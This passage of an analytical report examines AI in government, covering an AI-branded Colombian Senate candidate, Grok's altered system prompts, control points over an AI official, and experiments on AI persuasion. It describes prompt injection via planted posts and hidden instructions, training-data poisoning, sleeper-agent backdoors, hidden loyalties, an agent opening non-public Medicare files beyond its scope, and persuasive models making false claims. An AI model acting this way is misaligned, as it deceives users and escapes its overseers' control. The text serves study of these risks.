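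People without a reliable internet connection would have no say. Latinoamérica21's *From artificial intelligence to artificial wisdom* describes deep digital gaps affecting Latin America's Indigenous peoples, more than 40% of whom live in relative poverty. The platform was also open to Colombians who are not Indigenous. If 400 of the 600 people who replied were not Indigenous and supported the bill by 250 to 150, while the 200 Indigenous users opposed it by 140 to 60, the total would be 310 to 290 in favor. The holder of an Indigenous seat would then have to vote for a bill that 70% of the Indigenous participants opposed.

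Whoever made the infographics would have more influence than any user. If a bill funded rural clinics and also sped up mining permits, the result could depend on which the infographic showed first. Italy's Five Star Movement had a similar problem in 2019, when its members voted online on whether the Senate should let prosecutors try Matteo Salvini, the interior minister, for keeping migrants aboard a coastguard ship. The party asked whether he had delayed their landing to protect an interest of the state, and about 59% voted yes, which was the vote to block the trial. The wording made the result hard to trust, although members might have given the same answer to a neutral question.

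The software could also sort replies incorrectly. If it misread 11 supporters as opponents, the result would change to 299 in favour and 301 against. A yes or no button would prevent this, but it would remove much of the need for AI. Like bids in a tender, written replies could contain hidden instructions for the model. In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested how such attacks, known as prompt injections, can redirect a consensus that a model draws up from people's opinions.

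Creating multiple accounts would be a simpler way to cheat. Twenty-one fake accounts voting no would be enough to defeat the bill. Aase told Acosta that at least 100 people had to approve each decision, and that "you cannot manipulate a hundred if you don't even know who they are". But one person with 100 accounts could meet that requirement.

The campaign relied on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, to prevent fraud. The blockchain could show that nobody had changed a vote, but not that each account belonged to a different person. The operator could check accounts against national identity cards, but it would then need a way to keep people's names separate from their votes. Armed groups in Colombia threaten and kill Indigenous leaders, so a leaked list of who opposed a mine could endanger the people on it. Redondo admitted that data security needed work, and the system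 ran on three small servers.

### A delegate or a trustee

Congress often changes a bill before voting on it. If senators rewrote the mining article an hour before the vote, Redondo would have instructions only for the old version. He could ask the users again, abstain or decide for himself what they would want.

Political theorists have long disagreed about what a representative should do in such cases. A delegate carries out the voters' instructions, even bad ones, while a trustee decides what would be best for the voters and answers to them at the next election. Edmund Burke made the best-known case for trustees in 1774, when he told his new constituents in Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to their opinion betrays them. He also argued that debate in Parliament is pointless if people hundreds of miles away have already decided the matter. Burke withdrew from the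 1780 election in Bristol when he was about to lose the seat.

Supporters of the delegate model argue that voters know their own lives, and that "judgement" is a convenient excuse for a politician who wants to ignore them. Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), rejected both extremes. She argued that a representative must be free to act independently but should not normally be at odds with the voters' wishes, and should have a good explanation for any conflict with them.

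Gaitana's campaign promised a delegate that would vote as instructed. This is the easier role for software because anyone can check whether the vote matched the instructions. But such a delegate hardly needs AI. Demoex, a local party in Vallentuna, near Stockholm, won a council seat in 2002 and had its councillor vote as people decided on its website.

AI could add more by estimating what the 9,400 silent users would have said. Gudiño-Rosero tested this with choices that 267 Brazilians had made between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential election. He trained language models on data from half of the participants and had them predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political orientation. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For left-wing participants, the models also did better than assuming that people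 want whatever their side's candidate proposes. These models are several generations old, and newer ones might do better.

But a model with 77% accuracy can still get the majority wrong. Suppose that 5,200 of the 10,000 users support a bill, and the model correctly identifies 70% of the supporters and 84% of the opponents, for an overall accuracy of about 77%. It would count 3,640 real supporters and 768 misclassified opponents, for a total of 4,408, so a 52% majority would look like a 44% minority. Such uneven errors are realistic, since all six main models in the thesis predicted left-wing and university-educated people's choices more accurately than other people's. Language models may also represent remote and offline Indigenous communities poorly, according to the thesis, because they contribute little to the training data.

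A system that guesses what silent users want and votes accordingly is acting partly as a trustee, not purely as a delegate, because it relies on its own judgement where users gave no instructions.

An AI system serving as a full trustee would have one advantage over human candidates. Before the election, voters could ask it how it would vote on hundreds of hypothetical bills, including awkward ones that a politician would avoid. But its answers would be useful only if they were stable and the operator kept the same model and system prompt after the election. Gudiño-Rosero found that some models changed their choice between two policies when he reversed the order of the options, and that consistency could fall below 70%. A trustee should change position after hearing a better argument, but not because the options are in a different order.

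Redondo would have had to act as a trustee whenever the app gave no clear answer. Aase said the people in Congress would decide the direction of the proposed laws once users had reached a consensus, which would have given them even more freedom. In Ynet's version, they would have followed the count. A voter could reasonably have supported one arrangement and opposed the other.

### Why the seats are reserved

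To protect Indigenous interests, Colombia reserved seats for members of Indigenous communities rather than requiring every senator to consult those communities. Anne Phillips called this approach "the politics of presence" in her 1995 book of that name. She argued that people who have lived as members of an excluded group notice things that well-meaning outsiders miss, and that their absence from government also signals to the group that it does not belong there.

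Jane Mansbridge added a practical reason in 1999. Many issues arise only after an election, so voters have given no instructions about them. A representative who shares the group's experience is more likely to see quickly how a new proposal would affect it. A Zenú senator might realise that one clause in a fisheries bill would ruin a particular village. An app would help only if its infographics included the clause and somebody from the village replied.

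An avatar with Indigenous features has no such experience, so Gaitana alone could not have fulfilled the purpose of the seat. Redondo and Rincón came much closer, since both had Indigenous ties and would have attended Congress in person. But the more strictly they followed the app, the less their own experience could have affected their votes. They could still have spoken in debates, raised problems in committee and told users what the infographics had left out.

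Colombia is stricter about who may hold these seats than about who may vote for them. In the same election, its electoral council was considering whether to revoke the registration of another candidate for the Indigenous House seat, whom a Zenú association had endorsed, because he allegedly lacked the qualities the constitution requires of someone representing Indigenous communities (CNE, 2026). But people who are not Indigenous may help choose the holders of these seats, so Gaitana's open platform would have made an existing weakness worse.

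### The record of AI candidates

Gaitana's result was poor, but only one earlier AI candidate is known to have won more votes.

| Candidate | Place and date | The idea | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mayor | Tama, Japan, 2018 and 2022 | A human candidate promised to let AI guide the city's policies | 4,013, then 516 |
| SAM | New Zealand, from 2017 | A chatbot would learn voters' views and stand for parliament | Did not reach the ballot |
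| Alisa | Russia, 2018 | Supporters proposed the technology company Yandex's voice assistant for president | Did not reach the ballot |
| Leader Lars | Denmark, 2022 | A chatbot would lead the Synthetic Party, with policies drawn from fringe parties | Did not reach the ballot |
| AI Steve | Brighton, United Kingdom, 2024 | Businessman Steve Endacott would vote in parliament as local people decided through an AI system | 179 |
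| Gaitana IA | Colombia, 2026 | Two human candidates would follow the votes of an app's users | Under 3,000 |

Gudiño-Rosero writes that the early attempts attracted more support from the media than from voters. This is fair for Tama, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, where the vote fell by 87% between the two elections. It is less fair for SAM, Alisa and Leader Lars, because nobody could vote for them. Miller's 327 votes in Cheyenne are also hard to interpret.

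Japan's small AI Party has since won one seat, with a human candidate. Tsukasa Yuji was elected to the town assembly of Kosaka, in northern Japan, in March 2024. Because the party's nominee was a person, his victory doesn't show that the town wanted an AI system on its assembly.

### What people tell pollsters

According to Gudiño-Rosero, more than 60% of participants in a 2024 study would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. The figure probably comes from *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reports three studies of people in the United Kingdom. Participants wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise these groups rather than decide alone. They also thought AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content.

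A weight of 25% gives AI less power than it seems to. If the politicians voted and their votes together counted for 75%, the AI could change a yes-or-no decision only when the politicians were split by less than two to one. The participants probably didn't do this calculation and may have pictured an adviser whom politicians take seriously. Either way, they approved of an arrangement in which politicians stay in charge.

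In a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries by IE University, in Spain, 25% were in favour of "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of their country". That could reflect trust in machines or disgust with politicians. The question didn't specify whether anyone could overrule the AI.

For *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed people in the United Kingdom and Japan in November 2024 about uses of AI in politics over the next few years. Respondents separately rated their support for AI that helps politicians ("AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions") and AI that replaces them ("AI or robots taking decisions for politicians"), on a scale from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely").

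| Country | People in the analysis | Average support for AI helping | Average support for AI deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 990 | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Japan | 2,117 | 2.48 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible answer when asked about AI deciding for politicians, and almost half did so when asked about AI helping politicians. The word "robots" may have put some people off AI deciding. But the difference between the two results is consistent with *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, which reviewed 251 studies and found that people are more supportive when AI adds to human abilities than when it replaces human judgement.

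Support also depends on the type of decision. About a third of Danes would let AI decide instantly whether they could have a building permit, while only a fifth would use it for a diagnosis, according to the University of Southern Denmark's *Danes' support for AI in their interactions with the public sector*. There are usually written criteria for granting a permit but none for voting in Congress on mining or abortion, and the British participants thought AI less suitable for ideological decisions like these.

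Gaitana's plan depended on people taking part as well as approving. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, ran an experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Each participant read about six tasks in running a public discussion, such as summarising arguments or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. Participants then said how interested they would be in joining such a session. They were less willing to join when AI did the task, and they expected a worse discussion. Those who saw AI as risky were put off most. An app like Gaitana might therefore attract AI enthusiasts and then count their opinions as the community's.

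### From approval to votes

Unlike approving of AI in a survey, voting for Gaitana meant giving up a vote in the ordinary Senate race, because voters had to choose between that ballot and the Indigenous one. On the Indigenous ballot, Gaitana faced parties with years of experience representing Indigenous communities. A voter could like the idea of the app and still think another candidate would do more about land rights.

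The survey questions also described AI in the abstract, whereas voters had to judge a particular project with unclear rules and weak security. Few of the studies covered anything like Gaitana, and support for an AI adviser or a 25% share is weak evidence of support for a senator who must obey an app. British, Danish and Japanese respondents may differ from Colombians.

Many of these opinions are also weakly held, so they are unlikely to decide how someone votes. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that people saw AI decisions as less problematic if they had first answered a question about human decisions. King's College London describes a study in which workers' views on AI in government changed after they read expert commentary, but not after a good or bad experience with an algorithmic boss. The change was still measurable days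 later. Sceptics became more supportive after reading about accuracy and consistency, while information about racial bias reduced support.

Gaitana's campaign may also have appealed to people who are less open to AI in politics. Its party called itself the Anti-system Indigenous Political Movement, according to La Tercera's *La candidata hecha con IA que compite en las elecciones legislativas*, and Redondo presented the project as a challenge to sitting politicians. Pickering and colleagues found that Japanese respondents who trusted the government more were also more willing to let AI decide, while in the United Kingdom such trust made no clear difference. They also cite German research in which people with populist views tended to be sceptical of AI in politics. If Colombians are similar, few voters would like both the anti-establishment message and the AI candidate.

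The total of fewer than 3,000 votes does not measure how many Colombians want AI in politics, because little-known candidates usually do badly with or without an avatar. A fairer test would be to describe the same candidate to two random groups of voters, mention the app to only one group, and compare how many in each would vote for the candidate.

Later in 2026, some members of Colombia's Congress used ChatGPT to draft a legislative proposition, which led to a debate about ethics and transparency, according to Pulzo's *Congresistas de Colombia usan inteligencia artificial para redactar proposición legislativa* (2026). Surveys suggest that people object less to this sort of help than to an AI senator. But voters weren't asked about it, whereas they could reject Gaitana because its name was on the ballot.

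## Grok's altered instructions and who controls an AI official

Most governments that gave an AI system a post would be relying on a system that its developer could change at any time, as members of Colombia's Congress did when they had ChatGPT draft a proposition. In 2025, changes to the instructions behind Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, twice altered its public behaviour overnight. Grok had millions of users who could see that something was wrong, but an AI official might have very few users to notice such a change.

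### The incidents of May and July 2025

Grok answers questions in its own app and replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. On 14 May 2025, its replies on unrelated subjects began to include remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that white people there are the victims of an extermination campaign. When a user asked how many times the television channel HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then began discussing "white genocide", according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025).

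xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. Someone had got round the company's review process early that morning and told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI did not say who. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers at all hours, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company had given a similar explanation in February, after someone told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

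Jennifer Golbeck, a professor at the University of Maryland, found that Grok gave the "white genocide" answer almost regardless of what she typed. Newsday reported that she thought someone had hard-coded the answer and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. If so, the public found out only because of that mistake. If the instruction had covered only questions about South Africa, people who asked them would have received slanted answers, and few would have suspected an altered prompt.

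The second incident began late on 7 July. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in some posts and made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames in others, according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. xAI apologised and explained that an update had accidentally restored old instructions. Under those instructions, Grok was not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so a hateful post could draw a hateful reply. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company removed the old code and said it was publishing the new prompt.

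xAI had promised to publish Grok's prompts nearly two months earlier. But the lines it blamed did not appear in any of the published versions, according to the independent AI researcher Simon Willison, so someone who had read them all would have had no warning.

xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. On the day of the apology, however, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative quotes him. Both explanations are probably partly right. The old instructions set off the posts, but Willison passes on a good point from Ian Bicking, who observed that a small change to the prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. The same instruction can be harmless with one model and disastrous with another. A government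 that moves its old prompt to a new model would therefore have to test the two together.

### Grok in the US government

On 14 July 2025, two days after the apology, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TRT World's *Pentagon awards $200M AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk’s xAI*. In September, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, agreed to a price of 42 cents per agency for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. FedScoop noted that the agreement followed reported delays over xAI's controversies.

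The 42-cent offer runs until March 2027, according to GSA (2025), and xAI also committed engineers to help agencies use the models. This is useful to agencies with no AI specialists, but it also means xAI's staff may help decide how the government's copy of Grok behaves. Agencies could also come to depend on Grok before they know what it will cost after the offer ends.

On 31 August 2026, the department, by then renamed the Department of War, added Grok for Government and a military version of ChatGPT to its internal platform, GenAI.mil. More than 1.7 million of its roughly three million personnel had used the platform, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Both chatbots are allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified information. The department suggested using Grok for market research and supply chains, and *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield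 AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026) mentions disaster response and resource allocation as possible uses of ChatGPT. These roles are advisory, but advice on where to send rescue teams can matter as much as many ministers' decisions.

When the department announced the plan in December 2025, it promised staff "real-time global insights" from X, according to The Western Journal's *Elon Musk's AI Company Confirms Deal With War Department*. MeriTalk's list of launch functions does not include this feature. If the department adds it, anyone with an X account could try to influence the advice officers receive.

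### Five ways to change an AI official

Retrieved documents, such as posts on X, are one of at least five points at which someone could change how an AI official behaves.

| Point of control | Who can make a change | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and anyone whose writing it collects | Almost nobody, unless the developer looks for it |
| Fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples | The developer, or an operator with its own copy of the model | Testers who compare the model before and after |
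| System prompt | The operator, and sometimes the developer | Anyone allowed to read it, or users if the change is clumsy |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever writes, edits or selects them | A reader who checks the sources |
| Model updates | The developer | An operator who repeats the same tests after each update |

Outsiders can tamper with the training data because developers collect much of it from the internet. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added 250 doctored documents to the training data of models with up to 13 billion parameters. The models then produced gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Gibberish is easy to spot and does little harm, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a much larger model favour a political party. But the number needed hardly grew with model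 size, which suggests that a larger volume of training data would not dilute such attacks.

If an employee fine-tunes a model on several hundred conversations that flatter one ministry, the effect is spread across billions of numbers, leaving no text for an inspector to read. A change to the system prompt takes minutes and is much easier to find, because it is written in ordinary sentences, but an inspector must still have the right to see the prompt the system is actually using.

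People can influence a system without access to it by planting text in the documents it retrieves. Willison describes how, in February 2025, a user planted instructions in posts on X that made Grok 3 answer a made-up keyword with a haiku praising an AI product. Retrieval can also go wrong without an attack. After the July incident, people who asked Grok 4 for its surname sometimes got "MechaHitler", because it searched the internet and found jokes about its own earlier posts.

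Updates are the hardest to judge because most of them are improvements. A new model might summarise planning appeals more accurately and also side with the developer slightly more often. An operator who tested only the summaries would miss the second change and approve the model.

xAI credited the millions of people on X with helping it to identify the July posts quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). A cabinet's adviser might have 30 users, who receive confidential answers and seldom ask the same question twice. A change that X users spotted within hours could go unnoticed there for months.

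### Orders that nobody can refuse

In October 1973, US President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy also refused, and the next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox. The refusals alerted the country, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. Nixon resigned ten months later.

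Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that replacing officials and soldiers with AI would remove a check on leaders who try to seize power or keep it illegally. Such leaders have always needed many other people to cooperate, and enough of those people can stop the attempt by refusing, resigning or talking to the press. A leader whose AI systems do the same work and obey every order no longer needs them.

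They also warn that someone could give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to serve a particular person or group while behaving normally in tests. The developer's executives, a few employees or an intruder could do this. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, the loyalty could pass to later models. If a government used one such model in every department, the same hidden loyalty would affect all of them.

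For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against prompts meant to provoke it could even teach a model to hide it better. The experiment did not test whether an AI official could be made secretly loyal to a person, which would be more complicated than a reaction to a date.

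Grok 4 had a cruder version of the problem, apparently by accident. In July 2025, users saw it search X for Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. Willison reports xAI's explanation that the model could identify xAI as its developer and searched for the company's or Musk's views to align its answers with them. xAI then added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. Users noticed the behavior because Grok displayed its searches. If the model had learned Musk's opinions in training, it would not have needed to search for them, and users would have seen only the answers.

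One reply to Davidson and his co-authors is that AI systems can also refuse orders. Developers already train models to decline some requests. A model trained to reject unlawful orders can't be threatened with the loss of a pension, and every copy of it would refuse, whereas Nixon needed only one willing official. Human officials have carried out many illegal orders. Davidson and his co-authors also want developers to build models that refuse them.

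However, a government can retrain a model it owns or replace one it rents. In February 2026, xAI agreed to let the US military use Grok in classified systems, according to a Turkish-language report in *Kıbrıs Manşet* of an *Axios* story. At the time, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude without restrictions, while Anthropic wanted to restrict its use in areas such as autonomous weapons. It was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude, and the public did learn of the dispute. But a government with several suppliers can get round a refusal much as Nixon did.

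Another reply is that a single AI minister replaces hardly anyone. Diella has not replaced any soldiers or tax inspectors, so Albania's government still depends on people who can refuse orders. The objection is stronger against the Emirati plan to move half of the government's services and operations to AI agents. Even there, a complete log of orders could make unlawful ones easier to prove than spoken instructions to a clerk, provided that somebody outside the government keeps the log.

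### Governments that need people less

Citizens could also lose influence without a coup or a hidden loyalty. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people because people vote, protest and make demands, and because governments need their work and taxes. As AI takes over the work, governments need people less, and people's demands lose some of their force. For example, a strike by tax inspectors puts no pressure on a minister whose ministry doesn't need them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented.

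Kulveit and colleagues expect the process to reinforce itself. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit lobbying for rules that let them replace more. Officials who insist on keeping people may lose out to those who do not. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

Oil states are a partial test, since they too can live on income that does not come from their citizens' work. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic, and the United Arab Emirates fits that pattern. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed individual countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil and has remained one, so established institutions may protect citizens when the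 state no longer depends on their taxes. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and police, and it might not need them in the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out organised resistance. It includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and that the direction of change can reverse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door, with people deciding whether to go through it.

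Jedlička is right that people would resist, but they may not succeed. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that AI could also give states new influence over what people believe, which would make resistance harder to organise. Public employees who want to keep human officials in certain posts can strike for it today, while the government still needs them, but they would have much less bargaining power after it had replaced them.

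### Systems that exceed their authority

AI systems can also exceed their authority without tampering. In June 2026, one of the OpenAI agents that got into government websites opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

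This would be a serious fault in an official. Courts can strike down even a wise decision if it goes beyond the official's legal powers. A procurement system that opened a company's confidential files to compare bids more thoroughly could ruin the tender, even if it chose the best one. The company could also reasonably ask who else had seen the files.

Training may encourage such behaviour. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, and an agent that gets past obstacles will complete more of them. Unless training also penalises the agent for ignoring limits, it may learn to treat a restriction like any other obstacle. A system prompt instruction to stay within its powers would then be weak protection.

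How much harm an AI official could do depends on what the operator connects it to. An agent with login details for three ministries can open a patient's file, while a system that only writes briefings for a minister cannot, however badly it behaves. Governments should therefore limit an AI official's access as they limit a junior clerk's, with passwords and permissions that the system cannot change.

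OpenAI's decision is partly reassuring because the company found the fault before it released the model. But OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided how to respond to the results. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and any government considering that model for a public role should ask for its results on the same tests.

### Audits, published prompts, frozen versions and public models

An outside audit would reduce a government's dependence on the developer's word, but auditors need to do more than question the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed. Most governments that rent a model have the same limited access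 as the fourth team unless their contract gives them more.

Spot checks can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose that an AI official unfairly favours a particular company in one of every thousand cases. An auditor who examines 500 cases at random has only about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including an unfair one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 3,000 cases. If the favouritism depends on a phrase that appears only in that company's bids, an auditor who makes up test bids may never trigger it. An audit also covers only the version that the auditors examined, so the government would have to repeat it after every update.

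Publishing the system prompt would let journalists and opposition parties find a biased instruction. It would not reveal a bias from training, and it works only if the published prompt is the one in use. Willison recommended that xAI's public collection of prompts update automatically whenever a prompt changes, which would have helped in July 2025. In October 2025, xAI described the collection as covering the Grok chat assistant and the bot on X, and did not mention the government version.

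Freezing the model version would stop the developer from replacing a tested model with an untested one during a term of office. But it would not have prevented either Grok incident, because in both cases the instructions changed while the model stayed the same. A government would also have to freeze the prompt and the surrounding software, and require two people from different institutions to approve any change. The frozen system would also keep its faults. If someone found a way to trick it during the first month, the government would have to either break the freeze or leave a known weakness in place for years.

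Public ownership would end the dependence on a private company, which could otherwise shut an official down, as OpenAI did when it closed VIC's account. Running a downloaded model would also end that dependence, as Victor Miller recognised when he planned to switch to Llama. According to FedScoop, xAI has released an older model, Grok 2.5, for anyone to download. However, xAI trained that model, and a government agency that downloaded it would also get any hidden loyalty it had.

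A government-trained model would avoid that risk but give the government all five points of control. The investigation of Albania's AKSHI suggests that public managers are not automatically more trustworthy than private ones. A democracy could give the model to a body that ministers cannot dismiss, such as an independent electoral commission, and let the courts examine it. If the rulers can replace the commissioners and judges, public ownership would mostly give them a more obedient official.

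## Experiments on how well AI systems persuade people

An operator who controls an AI official controls both what it decides and what it argues for. This matters more if the system is persuasive, and in text conversations the strongest systems now change more minds than champion debaters do. The effects shrink a great deal within months, and nearly all the evidence comes from paid participants, but a public office could overcome both limits more easily than a political campaign could.

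### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with either a human or an AI system, without being told which. Their partner tried to change their mind, and afterwards they rated the proposal again. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

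| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a £1,000 prize. After they lost to AI, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant, and AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34%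 after talking to the different groups of humans.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation of about ten minutes. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p.

The set-up suited AI in some ways, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, start typing while they waited for a reply, or use their voices and faces as canvassers normally do. The results therefore don't show that an AI minister would win a debate in parliament. But most people who deal with an AI official would do so by typing, as they did with MyCity and Diella.

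### Facts, training and tailoring

AI was more persuasive largely because it wrote more. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuaders who made more claims changed more opinions. These limits also made AI's conversations less enjoyable, so the drop in claims may not fully explain the result. However, ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much people felt they had learned.

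*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, found a similar result. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned the models different instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. No other instruction worked as well, and some, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than the instruction only to be persuasive.

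Training also made the chatbots more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o many times its size. The gain was much smaller for the leading commercial models. A party or ministry without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot from a small model, and a developer's rules against political use would not stop it.

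A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its later training did. Using ten times as much computing power in initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A routine update from the developer could therefore make an AI official noticeably more persuasive even if no one in the government asked for it.

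Personal tailoring, which worries many people most, added little. Giving models the participant's existing opinion, the reasons for it and details such as age and party produced an average gain of 0.43 points, and no version of tailoring gained more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, whereas in the British experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The British project was large enough to detect modest differences, so its result is probably more reliable.

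Voters are harder to persuade about a presidential candidate than about an unfamiliar policy. In late summer 2024, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study in *Nature*. Chatbots that discussed policy and gave specific evidence were more persuasive than those that discussed personality.

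Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with about 1,500 people, and Poland, with about 2,100. Scientific American reports that the effects there were larger. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, puts them at about ten points. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a shift of at least ten points. Most Americans had held an opinion of Trump for years, but far fewer had one about psychedelics law. Routine government matters, such as procurement thresholds and water charges, are more like the ballot measure than the presidential race in this respect.

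### More claims, more of them false

The instructions and training that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. But when researchers told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would move opinions by about 16 points on average, and by more than 26 among people who started out opposed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average system in the experiments made about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

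The falsehoods do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model probably makes false claims because it states so many facts that it runs out of ones it has learned well. In principle, a government could therefore have a system that is both persuasive and accurate, and some models in the 2026 study were more accurate than the humans.

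Listeners can't be relied on to tell true claims from false ones. In a 2026 study, people's suspicion that their conversation partner had lied or made things up had almost no relationship to how many of the partner's claims were false. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. MyCity's users might discover its mistakes when they were fined, but someone who hears a false figure about a pension reform may never have a reason to check it.

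Accuracy can also differ by political side. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims, though all the chatbots had instructions to stick to facts. An official system might treat two parties' policies unequally without anyone telling it to. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes Argyle calling biased but persuasive fabrications "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance".

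### What three points could do in a referendum

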